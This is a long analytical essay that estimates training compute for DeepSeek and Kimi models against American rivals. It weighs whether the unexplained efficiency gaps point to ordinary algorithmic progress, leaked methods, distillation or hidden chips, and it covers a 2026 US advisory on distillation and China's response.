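Llama 3.1 405B is the easiest comparison because Meta published its training compute. The run took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 30.84 million GPU-hours, and the model came out in July 2024, five months before V3. Llama used 11.5 times as much compute as V3 by the rule of six, or 10.3 times as much with V3's attention work included. It also used 11.1 times as many GPU-hours, so 11 is a reasonable round figure.

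The gaps in FLOP and in GPU-hours agree because the two labs' chips averaged the same speed, about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second. The speedups from FP8 and overlapping communication probably did little more than make up for the heavy communication in a mixture-of-experts model and the H800's slow links. DeepSeek needed a ninth to a twelfth of the chip time because it performed proportionally fewer operations.

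The table divides the shortfall by the gain from five months of ordinary progress, and then by the gain from mixture-of-experts. It uses both the best estimate of the mixture-of-experts gain, 2, and a generous upper limit, 3.5.

| Rate (r) | Allowance over 5 months | Unexplained | Unexplained after a mixture-of-experts gain of 2 | After a gain of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a year | 1.6 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
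| 10 a year | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 20 a year | 3.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

Mixture-of-experts gets its own division because Meta chose to make Llama dense. Researchers had published the method years earlier, so Meta could have used it, and the resulting gap has little to do with the five months between the models. The measured yearly rates already include gains from labs that switched to mixture-of-experts, so some of the gain is counted twice and the last two columns are probably a little too low.

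The remaining difference depends on how one measures equal capability. DeepSeek tested the base models, before post-training, under the same conditions. The compute figures below include attention for all three models. The figure for Qwen2.5-72B assumes 18 trillion tokens at 394 billion operations per token, which Zhao and colleagues give for a dense model of that size.

| | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
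|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Prediction error on the Pile (lower is better) | 0.638 | 0.542 | 0.548 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 58.3 | 52.8 | 64.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 54.4 | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 53.0 | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 71.9 | 82.7 | 82.9 |

Llama predicts ordinary text about 1% better than V3, which is worth roughly a factor of 2 in training compute by the Chinchilla formula. After adjusting the compute gap between the models for that difference and for a factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts, V3 is unremarkable on this measure, with a factor of 1.7 left unexplained if algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year and almost nothing if it improves 10x a year.

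V3 is far ahead of Llama on exams, mathematics and programming, and the training data is probably the main reason. DeepSeek says it raised the share of mathematical and programming text in its training set and removed more duplicates. Qwen2.5-72B suggests how much the choice of data can matter. Like Llama, it is a dense model, and it came out two months later. It beat Llama on MMLU-Pro and MATH with about a fifth of the compute, but was much worse at trivia and at predicting text. Llama was therefore weak for its size on the tests where V3 looks most impressive. Epoch AI makes a similar point about Llama 3 70B, which took around twice V3's compute and does significantly worse on benchmarks.

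Compared with Qwen2.5-72B, V3's compute shortfall is only a factor of about 2, or 2.6 with Scher's higher estimate of Qwen's compute. Mixture-of-experts and three months of progress are enough to explain that, although V3 is also the better model, which would leave some of its efficiency unexplained. The weakness of this comparison is that Alibaba is a follower too. Nobody outside the company knows how much of Qwen's training data came from other labs' models, so Qwen may have the same advantage that critics suspect DeepSeek of having.

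### Against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The accusations concern the closed American models, whose developers don't publish their training compute. The usual figure for GPT-4o is inferred from Epoch AI's guess that o1 took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added relatively little compute, so GPT-4o itself would have taken nearly as much. It calls the number speculative.

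DeepSeek compared V3 with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is seven and a half months older. The two are roughly equal overall, though V3 scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions (59.1 against 49.9), and much lower on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall (24.9 against 38.2). Over that lag, the allowance for algorithmic progress is a factor of 2.0 if efficiency improves 3x a year and 4.2 if it improves 10x a year. The next table shows the unexplained factor if Epoch AI's guess is right, and if it is too high or too low by a factor of 2.

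| GPT-4o's training compute (FLOP) | Shortfall | Unexplained at 3 a year | Unexplained at 10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 6 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 × 10^25 | 12 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| 8 × 10^25 | 24 | 12 | 5.7 |

A guess that is off by that much matters about as much as the choice of rate. OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-4o is a mixture-of-experts model. If it is dense, each unexplained factor falls by about half.

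The only public clue to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute is Amodei's statement that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, Epoch AI's usual assumptions ($1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, and 15% to 35% of a 16-bit peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second) imply between 4 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Sonnet would then have used between 1 and 13 times as much compute as V3, a range too wide for the test to be very informative.

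The lag is uncertain too. Anthropic released Sonnet in June 2024, six months before V3, but DeepSeek tested the upgraded version from October, two months before V3. Amodei dates Sonnet's training to early 2024. Sonnet was also better at practical software engineering, resolving 50.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified against V3's 42.0%. V3 was clearly better at mathematics, partly because of the fine-tuning data from R1. When DeepSeek added such data to an earlier model, its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 74.6 to 83.2. Reasoning data can improve scores on such tests with little compute, so the scores exaggerate how much general training V3's compute provided.

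### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

Amodei called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". His argument has four steps:

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls by about a factor of 4 a year.
2. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, so an equally good model should by then cost a third or a quarter as much.
3. V3 is worse than Sonnet and GPT-4o by about a factor of 2 in compute, so it should cost about an eighth as much.
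4. Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so DeepSeek's $5.6 million is on trend at best.

The last step holds if Sonnet cost no more than about $45 million, which is eight times $5.6 million. Amodei wouldn't give the exact cost.

Amodei runs a competitor to DeepSeek, and he uses the essay to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which DeepSeek's success seemed to undermine. The factor of 2 in the third step is his own judgement and the most convenient part of his argument, but the conclusion holds without it. If Sonnet cost $30 million, the ratio is 5.4, and dividing by 3 or 4 leaves only 1.3 to 1.8. The cost of Sonnet matters much more, and only Anthropic can confirm it.

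Amodei's rate also seems to include gains from both better hardware use and better methods, so it suits a comparison in dollars but is somewhat too generous for one in FLOP. He credits DeepSeek with innovations, particularly in storing keys and values and in pushing mixture-of-experts further than before. He says he takes no position on whether DeepSeek used American models' outputs.

Epoch AI, which doesn't compete with DeepSeek, also saw V3 as ordinary progress. Its best guess in January 2025 was that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading labs in software efficiency. This is hard to reconcile with the later guess that training GPT-4o took 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If DeepSeek's methods at the end of 2024 were only as good as the leaders' methods in the middle of the year, V3 should have needed about as much compute as GPT-4o, but it used a twelfth as much. Either GPT-4o took far less than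 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or DeepSeek was more efficient than Epoch AI thought.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) likewise describes DeepSeek's gains as part of predictable industry trends, and cites a halving of compute requirements every eight months. That rate is too slow to support the claim, because over seven and a half months it gives an allowance of only 1.9 against a twelvefold gap. RAND calls V3 a GPT-4-level model, and counting from GPT-4's release 21 months earlier would raise the allowance to 6.2. But V3 is much better than the original GPT-4. It won more than 86% of comparisons with an early version of that model on Arena-Hard, where another AI model judges the answers.

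### R1 against o1

DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3 reasoning training, so nearly all of the compute behind R1 was spent on training V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the first stage, which produced a model called R1-Zero, took 512 H800s about 198 hours. The second stage, which produced R1, took the same chips about 80 hours. Creating fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. These add up to about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $295,000 at $2 an hour, which adds 5% to the cost of V3. The total excludes experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips.

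DeepSeek didn't disclose these figures when it released R1. Patel and colleagues suspected that it was hiding how many chips it had. Epoch AI instead estimated the compute from the training method:

- about 8,000 training steps
- 1,024 questions in each step
- 64 answers to each question, averaging 4,000 tokens
- 8 operations per active parameter per token

Multiplying these gives about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the first stage, which Epoch AI estimated cost $1 million. Epoch AI warned that the number of questions per step was a guess.

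The estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP was too high. To perform that many operations in the hours that DeepSeek later reported, each chip would have had to sustain about 1.7 × 10^15 per second, which is above the peak speed that Epoch AI uses. At V3's pre-training speed, all the reported hours for R1 come to less than 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The correction only lowers R1's total from Epoch AI's 4 × 10^24 FLOP to about 3.5 × 10^24.

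R1 and o1 perform similarly. DeepSeek published results for both on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on 6. Epoch AI suspects that o1 is somewhat better overall, since labs tend to publish the tests on which they do well. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens and DeepSeek charged $2.20, a far larger gap than any difference in compute. Epoch AI attributes most of the price gap to OpenAI's profit margin.

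Epoch AI's figures for training compute are 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1 and 4 × 10^24 for R1, a tenfold difference. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1. Over four months, algorithmic progress would account for a factor of 1.4 if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, or 2.2 if it improves 10-fold. That leaves a factor of 6.9 or 4.6 unexplained.

The comparison with o1 looks worse for DeepSeek than the one with GPT-4o, but it adds almost no new evidence. It reuses the guess for GPT-4o as the figure for o1, and the lag is shorter only because OpenAI added reasoning to a model that was already several months old. If the lag is measured from GPT-4o's release, it is eight months, and the unexplained factor is 4.8 or 2.2.

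The reasoning stage needs a separate comparison, but OpenAI has never published how much compute it used to teach o1 to reason. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI estimated that amount partly from R1, because the two models scored about the same. Using the estimate to show that R1 took suspiciously little compute would therefore be circular.

Followers could also copy this stage cheaply while reasoning training was new. Amodei says that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. Google released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1, and Patel and colleagues consider it about as good as R1.

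### DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

The newer Chinese models are harder to test because their compute and that of their rivals are less certain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the best candidate. *DeepSeek-V4* reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, which implies about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3. The true total is higher because DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then merged them into one.

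The result again depends on the comparison model. CAISI judged V4-Pro comparable to GPT-5, while DeepSeek's own tests placed V4-Pro ahead of GPT-5.2 on reasoning and slightly behind GPT-5.4. The table uses Epoch AI's speculative figure of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5's training compute and assumes that GPT-5.2 used the same amount.

| Comparison model | Lag | Shortfall | Unexplained at 3 a year | Unexplained at 10 a year |
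|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (CAISI's judgement) | 8 months | 6.8 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 (DeepSeek's judgement) | 4 months | 6.8 | 4.7 | 3.2 |

DeepSeek describes its model more favourably, which makes the model look more suspicious. V4 also used the Muon optimiser, which could explain a further factor of 1.1 to 1.9 if OpenAI used AdamW.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, describes a base model that activates 8 to 16 billion parameters and performs on a par with V4-Pro's base model in DeepSeek's own tests. If it trained on the same number of tokens, it took a third to a sixth of V4-Pro's compute, five months later. If the compute needed fell 10-fold a year, it would fall by a factor of only 2.6 over that time. The token count is unknown, and DeepSeek credits part of the gain to better selection of training data, so the design alone might have saved much less. But the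 comparison shows that a lab can cut the compute needed to match its own earlier model very quickly, so the higher catch-up rates are not absurd.

There is no credible estimate of Kimi K3's training compute. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives 104.2 billion active parameters but no count of training tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives both figures for the previous model, 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which imply about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. K3 would have taken about 1 × 10^25 FLOP if it trained on as many tokens as K2, or about 2 × 10^25 if it trained on as many as V4-Pro. Reasoning training would add to these totals.

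Either way, K3's training run was probably not small. Moonshot says that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, a gain over one year that is slightly below the cautious rate of 3 times per year. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes one source of this gain, a new way of passing information between layers that cut training compute by 20% in Moonshot's experiments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Kimi K3* that, after correcting for inflated benchmark scores, the model performs roughly as well as its size would suggest.

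A proper test would also need the compute of a comparison model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on one benchmark of professional work and second only to Claude Fable 5 on another, but Anthropic has not published the training compute of either Claude model. If K3 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, then with a lag of 1.4 months and a threefold efficiency gain per year, ordinary progress fully explains K3's performance only if the comparison model took no more than about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. With a lag of five months and a tenfold gain per year, the limit rises to about 5.4 × 10^25. If the comparison model took 2 × 10^26, ordinary progress would leave a factor of 3.7 to 8.5 unexplained.

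Moonshot's access to chips is no clearer. At V3's speed per chip, 2 × 10^25 FLOP would take 10,000 H800s a little over two months. In Lambert and Brand's podcast *Open models recap*, Florian Brand says it is really hard to know how much compute Chinese labs have, and he thinks chip smuggling grew substantially in the six to nine months before K3. Nathan Lambert, who includes chips that Chinese labs use in places such as Malaysia, agrees that the labs have much more compute than they did for the previous generation of models. If Brand and Lambert are right, K3's shortfall may be much smaller than its critics assume, and the dispute would be mainly about how Moonshot got its chips.

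## What the result says about theft

The test left an unexplained compute gap of roughly 3 to 6 times between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, and little or no unexplained gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B after adjustments. Neither result shows whether DeepSeek stole methods. A lab can beat the trend by a wide margin using only its own inventions, or steal a method and still land on the trend because the method only makes up for weaknesses elsewhere. An unexplained gap means that the analysis has missed some source of savings, which need not be theft. If the gap is fully explained, the model can be accounted for without theft. How strongly either result counts as evidence about theft depends on what DeepSeek could have learned in public, how often ordinary progress produces a gap that large, and how much copying the measured rate of progress already includes.

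### Whether DeepSeek needed a leak

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training techniques that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and estimates how much compute the experiments in each technique's original paper used. The Transformer experiments used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Half of the 36 techniques used less than 10^21 FLOP, which one of DeepSeek's H800s could perform in about five weeks at the speed it averaged while training V3.

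Nine of the 36 took almost no operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. But some needed a lot of hardware at once. One method for spreading a model over a cluster used as much computing power as about 480 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Barnett then counted how many techniques would have fitted under a strict cap. About half would have fitted if researchers could use no more operations than GPT-2's training took, and about half if they could use no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett infers that American export controls probably won't slow the invention of new methods in rival countries. But the compute behind new techniques has grown about 2.5-fold a year, leaving out those that took almost none, so the caps would exclude more of the recent ones. DeepSeek's best-known techniques are among the expensive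 ones:

| Technique | First published | Published by | Compute of the experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position encoding | February 2021 | A Chinese company | 9.6 × 10^19 |
| 8-bit number formats for training | June 2022 | A British company | 5.5 × 10^21 |
| FP8 training of language models | October 2023 | An American company | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeekMoE | January 2024 | DeepSeek | 1.2 × 10^23 |
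| Multi-token prediction | April 2024 | Company researchers in the US and France | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | DeepSeek | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Load balancing with a bias | August 2024 | DeepSeek | 2.8 × 10^21 |

All of these were public before V3 came out in December 2024, and all but the load-balancing method had been public for at least seven months.

Barnett lists 17 techniques for V3, of which DeepSeek developed five: the three in the table, its own version of multi-token prediction, and its tests of a method that trains a model to fill gaps in text. The experiments behind these five add up to about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or a sixth of V3's pre-training run. The cluster that trained V3 could have done them in about nine days. The real total is higher because papers mostly report the experiments that worked, and Barnett treats these figures as a lower bound. But even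 ten times as much compute would have occupied that cluster for only three months, and DeepSeek probably had access to many more chips.

So DeepSeek had the resources to invent the techniques it claims as its own. The catalogue can't rule out that DeepSeek also used leaked methods, because Barnett built it from techniques that developers disclosed, and a developer with a leaked method would have good reason not to mention it. Developers also tend to cite their own work, so DeepSeek's share of the 17 is probably too high.

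Compute may still have limited DeepSeek in another way, because a method that works in a small test can fail in a large run. Ho's essay for Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that lots of innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Anyone can read the published list of methods, but learning which of them fail at scale takes big experiments. A leak may therefore help a lab with few chips most by revealing which methods to avoid.

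That kind of knowledge also spreads lawfully, through gossip and hiring. A researcher who changes jobs knows which ideas worked at the old lab, even without taking any confidential files. So finding an unpublished method in V3 wouldn't by itself prove theft.

Ho has heard that Anthropic built its own reasoning model within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of o1, though Epoch AI published this in a footnote with a warning that it was hearsay. Anthropic is a rich lab and may have been working on the idea already. Still, if the story is true, a capable team can rebuild a major secret method very quickly after an announcement, without a leak.

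Outsiders have also examined DeepSeek's own methods. Other Chinese developers adopted multi-head latent attention, and the Fudan University team fitted it to models that DeepSeek had no part in building. R1 went through peer review at *Nature*, and reviewer Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the review also led DeepSeek to add details about the kinds of data it had used. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a published commentary, argues that the disclosure of training data was still opaque and that the work was hard to reproduce. DeepSeek published the algorithms in detail but not the data, so both views can be right.

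A leak from OpenAI is in any case a poor explanation for a large compute gap with an OpenAI model. If GPT-4o already used the leaked method, copying it would only have let DeepSeek match GPT-4o with about as much compute. So the leak would have to involve a method OpenAI found after training GPT-4o. To explain the whole twelvefold shortfall, OpenAI's secret methods would have had to become 12 times as efficient in not much more than the seven and a half months between the releases of GPT-4o and V3. DeepSeek would also have had to obtain nearly all of them before it began V3's 55-day pre-training.

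### How surprising a tenfold gap is

Ho's best guess for the yearly rate is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This makes it possible to estimate how often ordinary progress would cover a given shortfall. Both ends of the interval are a factor of 5 from the middle, so it is symmetrical in logarithms, and a bell curve is a natural shape to assume, although Ho didn't specify one. The calculation goes as follows:

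1. On a logarithmic scale (base 10), the best guess is 1 and the ends of the interval are 0.30 and 1.70, which are 0.70 away from it.
2. In a bell curve, 80% of the probability is within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle. The standard deviation is therefore 0.70 / 1.28, or about 0.545.
3. Progress over a lag of m months covers a shortfall S if r^(m/12) is at least S. In logarithms, log r has to be at least (12/m) × log S.
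4. The distance of that threshold from the middle, in standard deviations, is z = ((12/m) × log S − 1) / 0.545. The chance that progress covers the shortfall is the share of the bell curve above z.

For a tenfold shortfall in compute and a lag of seven months, the threshold is 12/7, or 1.71, on the log10 scale, which is a 52-fold improvement in efficiency a year. That gives z = 1.31, so about 10% of the curve is above the threshold. The table gives the chance for other shortfalls and lags.

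| Compute shortfall | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 63% | 83% |
| 5 | 2% | 36% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10% | 50% |
| 30 | practically 0 | 0.2% | 19% |

V3's shortfall against GPT-4o is about 12 over seven and a half months, which has a 9% chance of being ordinary progress. This is unusual, but dozens of labs release models, so several models will be in the top tenth by luck or skill, and those models attract accusations of theft.

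The 9% also depends on Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-4o. If the true compute was half as much, the chance rises to 33%, and if it was twice as much, the chance falls to 1%. Errors in the lag can change the result even more. R1 used about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI guesses for o1. The lag from the preview of o1 is four months, which makes the chance about 1 in 8,000. The lag from GPT-4o, on which OpenAI probably built o1, is eight months, which makes the chance 18%. An analyst could therefore use the same compute figures to present R1 as almost certainly suspicious or as fairly ordinary.

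At longer lags, the interval is so wide that only a very large gap would look suspicious. After 12 months, a lab would need about an 80-fold shortfall to be in the most extreme 5%. On Scher's estimate of 20 a year, with an interval from 2 to 200, it would need a shortfall of nearly 400-fold. A narrow interval has the opposite effect. The preprint by Ho and colleagues gives a rate of 2.7 a year, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.3. On that estimate, a tenfold shortfall after a year has a chance of about one in a million, compared with 50% on Ho's later guess. Ho was the lead author of the first estimate and the sole author of the second, so even one researcher's estimates can give very different results. Any conclusion about theft depends heavily on an interval that nobody can measure well.

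The tiny chances at short lags are misleading too. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 after one month with a fifth of the compute, which would be practically impossible on this calculation. The bell curve describes uncertainty about the average pace of the whole field, whereas any single model can be well above or below that average. One way to correct for this is to add a second spread, s, for the differences between individual models:

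total spread = √((0.545 × m/12)² + s²)

If about a third of models are more than a factor of 2 away from the trend, s is about 0.3, and the chance of a tenfold shortfall rises from 0.01% to 3% at four months and from 10% to 17% at seven. In the MMLU-Pro data of Mertens and colleagues, the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the 10th. With that much variation, the chances are 15% and 28%. These are upper limits, because part of the variation comes from errors in the compute figures.

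A low chance matters only if some other explanation makes the gap more likely. Suppose distillation gives a follower an extra threefold saving. A lab that used it would have a 58% chance of reaching a tenfold shortfall at seven months, against 10% for a lab that didn't, so the shortfall would favour distillation by about 6 to 1. With Scher's interval, the chances are 70% and 30%, and the ratio falls to 2.3 to 1. But the same arithmetic applies to any other source of a threefold saving, such as better training data, unreported chips, or mixture-of-experts if the comparison model lacked it, so a large remainder should raise suspicion of all of these equally.

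### Rates that already include copying

Some of the models used to measure catch-up rates learned from the outputs of stronger models, and the figures don't count the compute used to train those stronger models. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, Scher lists distillation and synthetic data among the reasons catching up may be faster than progress at the frontier.

This makes the test partly circular. Suppose an analyst explains V3 by raising the rate from 3x a year to 10x, which cuts the unexplained factor against GPT-4o from 6.1 to 2.9. But if the rate is higher because followers learn from the leaders' models, the analyst has only shown that DeepSeek did what followers usually do. The disputed part of the allowance is the ratio between the gains at the two rates, which is about 2.1 over seven and a half months and 3.3 over a year.

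Nobody knows how much of that factor distillation supplies. Ho points out that some studies tried to leave out distilled models and still found fast progress, and he isn't convinced that distillation makes the numbers add up. His essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* for Epoch AI collects the direct evidence:

- When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, they matched models with several times more pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond, and with orders of magnitude more on the MATH test. Ho finds the difference between the two tests suspicious.
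- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Its training included distillation along with other improvements, so 6 is an upper limit for what distillation contributed.
- Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the small model does clearly worse on some benchmarks.

Distillation takes very little text. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen used about 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, 0.03% of the text that V3 trained on. Distillation therefore adds so little to the FLOP count that an outsider can't detect it from that count. But it doesn't replace a strong base model. After this training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.1% on GPQA and the 1.5-billion-parameter one only 33.8%, compared with 71.5% for R1.

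Practitioners disagree about how much distillation matters. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes outputs from leading models as a good way to get a model started on reasoning, but not as the main driver of progress at Chinese labs. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert similarly says labs mainly use distillation in supervised fine-tuning, the stage where a model imitates good answers. It can teach the model a skill that the lab's own models lack, such as advanced physics. Lambert thinks the long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning that follows now contributes more to the final model than it once did, so distillation matters less. Just Security, a law and policy journal, concludes instead that China's efficiency gains clearly didn't rest on engineering alone. It cites Anthropic's disclosure that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated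 more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, a length Lambert has suggested, these would total about 160 billion tokens, far more than the Qwen experiment needed.

### The September 2026 advisory and China's denial

On 8 September 2026, the American government made its most detailed accusation so far. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to its scale and to the companies' use of it without permission. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

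The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million "misleading", because it leaves out the true cost of the data that the company obtained by distillation. This omission affects a comparison in dollars much more than one in FLOP. If the true cost means the price of the tokens, then at OpenAI's price for o1, $60 per million, 4 billion tokens would cost $240,000 and 100 billion would cost $6 million, more than the reported cost of the whole training run. If it means the cost of developing the American models, it would be far larger, but training figures for other distilled models leave that out too.

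The advisory is weaker evidence about the original V3 and R1 than about later models. The agencies name 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and several models on the list are newer, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, so they could have contributed only to later versions. GPT-5 didn't come out until August 2025, after the period the agencies give. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to the originals.

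There is a similar problem with Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train it, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect as a teacher model. The agencies may have evidence that Lambert hasn't seen. Their claims are also partly about different things, since a company can collect a lot of data without gaining much from it.

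China rejected the accusation the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributing the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". She also said that she hadn't read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless and without legal basis. Most of the ministry's statement defends distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies also use on Chinese models, so it disputes whether the conduct was wrong more than whether it happened.

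The ministry is right that American companies do this. Thinking Machines, an American lab, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar distinction when he defended legitimate distillation and condemned large-scale covert distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

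Calling all of this theft hides important differences. Strictly, distillation means training a model to match another model's probabilities for every possible next token. In everyday use, it means training on another model's finished answers, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes as closer to synthetic data. Those answers can teach a model how to solve a problem, but they don't reveal the design of the model that wrote them. DeepSeek could not have learned multi-head latent attention or FP8 training from GPT-4o's text. A leaked method would give a lab the technique but none of the rival's abilities, while stolen weights would give it the whole model.

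*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, notes that distillation isn't illegal and can't replace advanced computing power. In July, however, American officials warned their Chinese counterparts that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

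Some analysts offer a rival explanation that isn't much better at explaining low training compute. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had found ways to cut the complexity of attention by an order of magnitude. Processing long texts then takes much less compute, but most pre-training uses short passages, where the reduction is small.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

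An investigator can't tell from the FLOP comparison alone what caused a remainder, so they have to look for evidence that each possible cause would leave behind.

| Explanation | What it does to the compute comparison | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Own or public methods | Lowers the compute the lab needs | Complete ablations, and outsiders who get the same savings |
| Leaked method | Brings the lab level with its rival at best | Unpublished details that match the rival's, or documents and witnesses |
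| Stolen weights | Replaces most of the training run | Close similarity between the two models' parameters |
| Distillation | Leaves out compute that the rival paid for | The rival's usage records, or a slowdown after access ends |
| Hidden chips | Makes the reported compute too low | Chip counts or token counts that don't fit the report |

Complete ablations would help most with the first explanation. DeepSeek has published tests of its expert design, FP8, load balancing and multi-token prediction, but no comparable test of its training data. Data is probably the main reason V3 beat Llama at mathematics and programming, so this missing test matters most to the dispute. DeepSeek could run it by training a small model twice, once on its own mixture of text and once on a public collection, and publishing both results along with the origin of any text generated by other models.

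Outsiders, such as a university group, could do part of this by training one model with V3's published design and another with Llama's, both on public text. With a hundredth of V3's compute, each run would use about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 28,000 GPU-hours at V3's speed, and cost about $56,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. If V3's design saved about as much compute as DeepSeek's results imply, a secret method wouldn't be needed to explain the savings. If it saved much less, the difference would be a rough measure of what DeepSeek hasn't published. Small runs can't completely settle the question, because some methods work differently at full scale.

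A gain that no public method supplies would be stronger evidence of theft than a remainder in the test, but it would still not show where the gain came from. DeepSeek has invented several methods and could have kept another one secret. To tell invention from a leak, an investigator would need signs of copying. The most convincing would be arbitrary details, such as an odd setting that works no better than many others and that only the rival was using, because two teams are unlikely to make the same pointless choice independently. A shared good idea would be weaker evidence, since two teams can easily arrive at one separately.

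Distillation is easier to trace because it can affect how a model writes. Some researchers compare the words and phrases that models overuse to build something like a family tree. Ho says the results suggest DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but he isn't sure how much weight to give them because he has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's data. Chinese models sometimes claim to be Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's answers. But chatbot text has spread across the web, so a model can also pick up a rival's habits from ordinary pages. The American companies' own records would be better evidence, particularly if they showed how many tokens a lab collected before it trained a particular model.

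American efforts to block distillation may provide another test. If distillation is the main reason Chinese labs keep up, their lag should grow once they lose access to American models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* predicts that losing access wouldn't hamper them much. But Washington announced further limits on chip sales in November 2026, and a growing lag could come from either change. To separate the two effects, an analyst would have to compare labs that relied heavily on American outputs with labs that relied on them less but faced the same chip shortage.
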